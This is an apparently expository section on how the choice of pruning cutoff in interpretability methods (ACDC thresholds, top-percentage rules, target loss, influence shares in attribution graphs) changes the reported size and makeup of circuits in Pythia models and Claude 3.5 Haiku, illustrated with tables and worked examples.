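Researchers who agree on the units, the graph and the ablation still have to decide where to stop pruning. In a trained model, a few edges usually matter a lot and many matter a little, with no clear gap between the edges worth keeping and the rest. Moving the cutoff therefore changes the size of the circuit.

### Four rules for stopping

Most studies set the pruning cutoff in one of four ways. They keep every edge whose effect exceeds a minimum, keep a fixed percentage of parts starting with the highest-scoring, prune until the circuit's loss reaches a target, or keep the parts that account for a fixed share of the total influence.

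These rules can give different results even in a simple case. Suppose a model has only eight edges, whose contributions to the logit difference are additive. On task A, they contribute 0.60, 0.20, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, for a total of 1.00. On task B, they contribute 0.40, 0.36, 0.32, 0.28, 0.24, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, for a total of 2.00.

| Rule | What it holds constant | Edges for task A | Edges for task B |
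|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every edge that contributes at least 0.05 | The smallest effect worth keeping | 4 | 8 |
| Keep the top 25 percent of edges | The size of the circuit | 2 | 2 |
| Stop at a logit difference of 0.8 | The circuit's performance | 2 | 3 |
| Keep 80 percent of the total contribution | The share of the effect explained | 2 | 5 |

Depending on the rule, task B's circuit is the same size as task A's or up to two and a half times as large.

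A target loss suits comparisons like the one Gao and colleagues made between sparse and dense models, because every circuit has to do the task equally well. But a circuit can meet the target without matching the model closely. On task B, a circuit with three edges meets it with a logit difference of 1.08, about half the full model's. A fixed target is also stricter for some models than for others. If the target is 0.15, pruning can raise the loss by only 0.01 in a model that starts at 0.14, but by 0.13 in one that starts at 0.02.

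### How ACDC prunes

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC applies a minimum effect to one edge at a time. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes one incoming edge and replaces the activation on that edge with the value from an altered prompt. It then measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned model. If

KL without the edge − KL with the edge < τ

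the edge stays out for good. Otherwise, ACDC restores it. After trying every incoming edge of a node, the program moves on to the next node.

ACDC tests each edge in a model that has already lost many others, so the order of the tests matters. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either is enough on its own. ACDC drops the one it tests first, because the other is still there, and keeps the second, because removing both would destroy the behaviour. The circuit therefore includes one of the two edges, and the order determines which. A method that scores each edge in the intact model would give both low scores and might leave out both. Conmy and colleagues generally test later layers before earlier ones, and in one of their experiments the order did affect the results.

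The threshold τ limits the damage from each removal but not the total. For Pythia-410M, Makou and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.00025 and removed about 77,000 edges. If every removal had done nearly the maximum permitted damage, the divergence would have reached about 19, but it ended at 0.29. The same threshold can also lead to different totals. Pythia-70M and Pythia-1B both had a threshold of about 0.0016, but their circuits ended with divergences of 0.24 and 0.48.

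The formula printed in Makou and colleagues' paper compares τ with the total divergence, not with the increase from one removal. That cannot be the rule they applied, because the final divergences in their results are 150 to 1,100 times the thresholds.

The same minimum effect can also keep a connection in one graph and remove it in a more finely divided one. Suppose removing an edge into an attention head raises the divergence by 0.0012. With τ at 0.001, ACDC keeps the edge. If the graph splits it into query, key and value edges that each contribute 0.0004, ACDC removes all three.

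The threshold affects both how many nodes the circuit contains and which kinds. The IOI circuit includes some heads that lower the score of the correct name. ACDC recovered these heads only with very small thresholds, so a larger threshold gives a smaller circuit without them.

The cutoff hardly matters for some models. In two compiled models, Conmy and colleagues recovered the known circuit perfectly at any threshold above zero, provided they used zero ablation. If useful and useless edges were as clearly separated in trained models, the count would stay the same over a wide range of thresholds.

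### A top percentage fixes the size in advance

When researchers keep the top 10 percent of nodes, their cutoff sets the circuit's size. The size therefore gives no information about the task, as with Li and Subramani's circuits for single prompts. Such a study can measure how well a circuit of the chosen size works.

Circuits of equal size can work very differently. Makou and colleagues found circuits for the copying task with ACDC, then ranked the edges of the same models with EAP-IG and kept the same number. They also tried larger EAP-IG circuits to find the smallest tested size that reached half the full model's accuracy.

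| Model | Accuracy, ACDC | Accuracy, EAP-IG at the same size | Size at which EAP-IG reaches half the model's accuracy | Accuracy, EAP-IG at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 24% | 1.5 times ACDC's | 36% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 15% | 2 times | 49% |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 9% | 3 times | 58% |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 6% | 3 times | 58% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 2% | 5 times | 60% |

On one task in Pythia-1.4B, an EAP-IG circuit with five times as many edges as ACDC's still performs worse. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so the top edges may not form working paths from the input to the output. ACDC tests each edge with the other remaining edges in place. EAP-IG does well on the MIB benchmark, but this result shows that an edge count means little without a measure of the circuit's performance.

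Researchers can avoid choosing a single cutoff by comparing methods over a range of circuit sizes. Conmy and colleagues did this for a task in which the model completes a repeated name, such as "Dursley". With zero ablation, ACDC slightly outperformed two other methods, but only for circuits with more than about 20 edges.

### Eleven thresholds on five Pythia models

Makou and colleagues provide the most useful measurements of how much the ACDC threshold changes the count. They mainly wanted to know whether a model uses different circuits to copy rare and common words. They built prompts from four bands of word frequency, plus a control condition that samples words roughly as often as they occur in ordinary text. For each condition, they made three independent sets of prompts, called draws. Five models, five conditions and three draws per condition gave 75 circuits.

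The researchers chose a threshold for each model before extracting these circuits. They ran ACDC on the control prompts with 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001, each about 2.5 times the next. They ruled out any threshold if another one gave both a smaller circuit and a lower divergence. A filter then removed circuits that kept less than 80 percent of the model's accuracy, had a divergence of 0.5 or more, or fell outside an expected size range for that model. A person chose from the remaining circuits. The reported sizes therefore depend partly on how large the researchers expected the circuits to be.

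They published edge counts for the chosen threshold and its two neighbours. Because all the models shared one list of thresholds, the counts can be lined up:

| Threshold | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0040 | 295 | – | – | 551 | – |
| 0.0016 | 436 (chosen) | 904 | – | 939 (chosen) | 1,197 |
| 0.00063 | 590 | 1,396 (chosen) | 2,073 | 1,425 | 2,097 (chosen) |
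| 0.00025 | – | 2,138 | 3,444 (chosen) | – | 3,770 |
| 0.00010 | – | – | 5,949 | – | – |

Moving the threshold by one step changes the count by a factor of 1.35 to 1.8. Makou and colleagues give a factor of roughly 2 to 3, but that covers two steps, from the threshold below the chosen one to the threshold above it. The count does not level off in any model, so these data give no reason to call any one size the natural size of the copying circuit.

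The table also shows that the cutoff could explain the published difference in circuit size between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, whose graphs have the same number of edges. At the chosen thresholds, 0.00025 for the smaller model and 0.00063 for the larger, the smaller model's circuit is 64 percent larger, with 3,444 edges against 2,097. At equal thresholds, the larger model's circuit is slightly larger, with 2,097 edges against 2,073 at 0.00063 and 3,770 against 3,444 at 0.00025. This comparison is also imperfect, because equal thresholds don't guarantee equal divergence, and ACDC used 128 prompts for Pythia-410M but only 64 for Pythia-1.4B.

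Some differences are too large to explain in this way. Makou and colleagues also extracted circuits for subject-verb agreement. Three models had the same threshold available for both tasks:

| Model | Threshold | Edges for copying | Average edges for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.0016 | 904 | 99 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0016 | 939 | 151 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.00063 | 2,097 | 386 |

Copying takes between five and nine times as many edges as agreement. For Pythia-1.4B, the threshold would have to move about three steps to produce a gap that large, so the result doesn't depend on a small change in the cutoff. The altered copying prompts change five words, while the altered agreement prompts change only the number of one noun, so the result applies to the tasks as tested.

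The differences between frequency bands are much smaller. In Pythia-410M, circuits for the rarest of the four bands average 3,976 edges, 21 percent more than the 3,296 for the most common band. The same threshold was applied to every band, so the cutoff does not bias the comparison. But the differences were not statistically significant in any model after correction for multiple tests, and the agreement circuits were not consistently larger for rarer words.

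To check whether their conclusions depended on the threshold, Makou and colleagues compared the control circuits' transfer efficiency at different thresholds. Transfer efficiency is a circuit's average accuracy on the other four conditions divided by its accuracy on the control prompts. Moving one step from the chosen threshold changed it most in Pythia-1.4B, where it fell 5.5 percentage points, from 93.5 to 88.0 percent, as the circuit shrank from 2,097 edges to 1,197.

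This supports their claim that circuits found on one kind of word also work on others. It is weaker evidence that the smaller circuits are just as good, because a smaller circuit that lost the same proportion of its accuracy in every condition would have the same transfer efficiency.

### Similar counts from different edges

The edges in a circuit varied across the three draws of prompts, and they varied more in Pythia-1.4B than in Pythia-70M. Of the edges that appeared in at least one of the three circuits for a condition, 68 to 73 percent appeared in all three in Pythia-70M, compared with only 21 to 27 percent in Pythia-1.4B. On average, two of Pythia-1.4B's circuits for the same condition shared about 56 percent of their edges.

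The counts were much steadier. Across the three draws, the standard deviation of the number of edges was never more than about 7 percent of the average. For the rarest words in Pythia-1.4B, it was 52 edges, against an average of 2,567. A second ACDC extraction therefore seems likely to give a circuit of almost the same size but with a rather different list of edges. The sizes were probably stable partly because every run used the same threshold and search procedure.

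Running ACDC again with the same random seed did not always produce the same circuit. In one check on the agreement task, the count went from 31 edges to 27 in Pythia-70M, from 88 to 99 in Pythia-160M and from 405 to 429 in Pythia-1.4B. In Pythia-1B, the count was 153 both times, but some of the edges differed. A difference of about 10 percent between small circuits may therefore be only variation between runs.

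The circuits worked about equally well despite their differences. When Makou and colleagues tested a copying circuit on prompts from another draw, its accuracy was 99.0 to 101.7 percent of what it was on its own draw, depending on the model.

They also tested the edges that appeared in the circuits for only one frequency band. If these edges mattered only for that band, adding them to the edges shared by all conditions should help that band most. In Pythia-1.4B, they added 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the edges' own band. An equal number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points.

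Makou and colleagues also showed that their method can detect different mechanisms when they exist. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped much less than repeated extractions for the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The circuits had 73 to 91 edges for the copying rule and 29 to 47 for the memorised table.

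The unstable edges tend to be close to the cutoff. When Makou and colleagues ranked all the edges with EAP-IG, 59 to 84 percent of the edges specific to one band fell outside a circuit of the same size, while most of the edges common to every condition ranked well inside it. Small changes in the prompts could determine which of several dispensable edges ACDC keeps, much as the order of testing determines which of two duplicates it keeps.

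One remedy is to count only the edges that recur across conditions. For copying, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuit's accuracy in the models above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict, and in Pythia-1.4B the resulting circuit kept only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy. For agreement, the circuits made of edges found in at least three conditions had between 28 and 367 edges, depending on the model, and also performed about as well as the full circuits. However, extracting several circuits takes a lot of compute. The copying circuits and threshold sweeps together took about 736 GPU-hours.

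### The circuit counted and the circuit tested

An edge count can be misleading if the circuit is tested with more edges than the count includes. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges intact, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected outgoing edge. In Pythia-1.4B, a first-layer component has 392 outgoing edges. If the circuit includes one of them, an edge-level test keeps that one and a source-level test keeps all 392, but the reported size is the same.

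Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the edges shared by all five conditions:

| Model | Accuracy, selected edges only | Accuracy, all outgoing edges of the same nodes | Difference in points | Accuracy of the full circuits, selected edges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 29.5% | 51.3% | 21.8 | 41.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 61.8% | 95.4% | 33.6 | 92.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 51.4% | 98.9% | 47.5 | 96.4% |
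| Pythia-1B | 41.7% | 99.1% | 57.4 | 93.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12.4% | 97.4% | 85.0 | 87.9% |

In Pythia-1.4B, a set of edges that gets only one prompt in eight right looks almost perfect under the more generous test, because the extra edges supply what the selected ones lack. A researcher using this test could keep pruning long after the selected edges could no longer do the task on their own, and so report a circuit that is far too small.

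The 85-point figure, however, is for an incomplete circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, the full circuits reach 87.9 percent accuracy with only their selected edges, and the whole model reaches 97.9 percent, so source-level evaluation could add only about 10 points before matching the whole model. Source-level evaluation is most misleading when researchers compare partial circuits, such as the overlap between two tasks, or use the source-level score to choose the cutoff.

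Keeping more edges does not always raise the score. When Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, ablating single edges gave higher scores than ablating whole nodes, possibly because edge ablation also cut connections that lower the logit difference. It is safer to count whatever the test leaves intact, as MIB does for node circuits.

### Pruning an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs from transcoder latents and use a share of influence as the cutoff. Each graph describes how a model arrives at one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt tokens, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. An edge's weight is how much one node adds to another's input on that prompt.

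To calculate influence, they take the absolute value of every weight, then divide it by the total of all the weights entering the same node. Each node's incoming weights now add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If the matrix A holds the weights, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

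gives the influence of every node on every other. A² covers paths of two edges, A³ paths of three, and so on. When the graph has several output tokens, each one counts in proportion to its probability.

Suppose the output gets 0.6 of its input from a latent, 0.1 directly from a prompt token and 0.3 from an error node. The latent gets half of its own input from the token and half from a second error node. The latent then has an influence of 0.6, and the token has an influence of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, since it acts both directly and through the latent. Each error node has an influence of 0.3.

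The pruning algorithm first keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80 percent of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its weight by the influence of the node it enters, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98 percent of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues say these percentages are arbitrary and that they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs manageable.

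These settings typically reduce the number of edges about 500-fold and the number of nodes tenfold. The size before pruning depends on the prompt and the dictionary. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model, an average of 88 latents are active at each token, so a ten-token prompt starts with about 880 latents. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, averages 235, so the same prompt would start with about 2,350. The graph for a longer prompt starts larger, even if the extra words have little to do with the answer.

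The graphs for one prompt show how strongly the node threshold affects the result. The prompt names a fictional organisation, the International Advanced Security Group, and the model has to complete its acronym.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 multiplies the number of nodes by almost nine. Each additional point of completeness also takes more nodes as the threshold rises. The step from 0.70 to 0.80 adds 28 nodes and 12 points of completeness, while the step from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 99 nodes and 4 points. The count of 55 nodes for completing this acronym therefore depends on the default threshold.

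For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can save computing time by starting from the output and exploring the most influential nodes first. The search stops at a target number of nodes, which also limits the graph's size before pruning.

### Two scores that belong with the size

The replacement score measures how much a pruned graph explains. It is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along complete paths through latents, rather than from error nodes. In the small example above, the token has an influence of 0.4 and the two error nodes together have 0.6, so the replacement score is 0.4.

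The completeness score gives each node partial credit for the share of its input that comes from tokens and latents, then averages these shares with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the output. In the example, the share is 0.7 for the output, which has a weight of 1, and 0.5 for the latent, which has a weight of 0.6, so the score is (0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.6 ≈ 0.63. Arora and colleagues use an unrelated measure, also called completeness, that involves ablating the circuit.

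Both scores are useful because they can differ. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37. The two graphs explain individual steps about equally well, but the second traces much less of the answer back to the prompt. When researchers prune a graph, the removed nodes count as errors in both scores, so the scores account for what pruning removes.

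Neither score measures faithfulness in the usual sense, because calculating them doesn't involve running the model with only the 55 remaining nodes to see whether it still completes the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues did test on 20 prompts whether influence predicts the effect of ablating a latent, and found a correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another and the measured effect. That is good evidence that influence ranks nodes sensibly, but it does not show that the nodes above the cutoff would be enough on their own.

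### Computation outside the graph

Attribution graphs also stay small because they leave out how attention patterns are computed. Ameisen and colleagues fix each head's attention pattern at its value on the prompt, which makes the effects between latents linear and easy to add up. The graph can then show what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved.

For some behaviours, that is the main thing to explain. One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer almost directly, but leaves out how the model located it by matching the second "Aunt" with the first. The Pythia copying task relies on much the same matching, and its circuits have hundreds or thousands of edges, most of them involving attention. A small attribution graph for such a task would be small mostly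 because the method cannot represent this matching.

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When the model answers "B", the graph shows that the model copied the letter next to the correct answer, but not how it recognised which answer was correct.

### Merging latents into supernodes

Even a pruned graph is often too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues group latents with similar roles into supernodes. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three latents respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the three become one supernode. Six other latents that promote a D in the right position become another. A single edge then replaces up to 18 edges between the two groups, and its weight is an average over the latents that receive those edges.

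The researchers do this grouping by hand. They tried clustering the latents automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Two people could therefore draw different numbers of supernodes from the same pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues also chose not to measure how much the simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit latents that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that detect that a prompt is a maths problem. The number of supernodes describes only the simplified diagram, and the pruned graph's completeness score does not apply to that diagram.

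Cross-layer transcoders also merge some steps. For a prompt asking for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version replaces them with latents in the first layer. On a similar prompt about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may hide steps in the model's computation.

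### Sizes for one prompt and sizes for a task

An attribution graph's size belongs to one prompt, while most of the other sizes belong to a task.

| Study | Cutoff | What the size describes |
|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | A minimum effect per edge | One task |
| Makou and colleagues | A minimum effect per edge | One task, for each kind of word |
| Gao and colleagues | A target loss | One task |
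| Arora and colleagues, agreement circuits | A fixed number of top-scoring nodes | One task |
| Li and Subramani | A top percentage, then a consensus rule | One prompt, then one task |
| Ameisen and colleagues | A share of influence | One output token on one prompt |

Turning per-prompt sizes into a task size also requires deciding which latents to include. Suppose ten prompts each have a graph of 50 latents, of which 10 appear in every graph and the other 40 appear in no other graph. The task's circuit has 10 latents if it includes only the shared ones and 410 if it includes them all, while the average graph has 50.

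Circuits built from transcoder latents may have few latents in common across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, because feature splitting had left each latent active in only some of the contexts. A circuit containing only the latents common to all twelve prompts would therefore have no latent for producing "during", although the model produces it every time.
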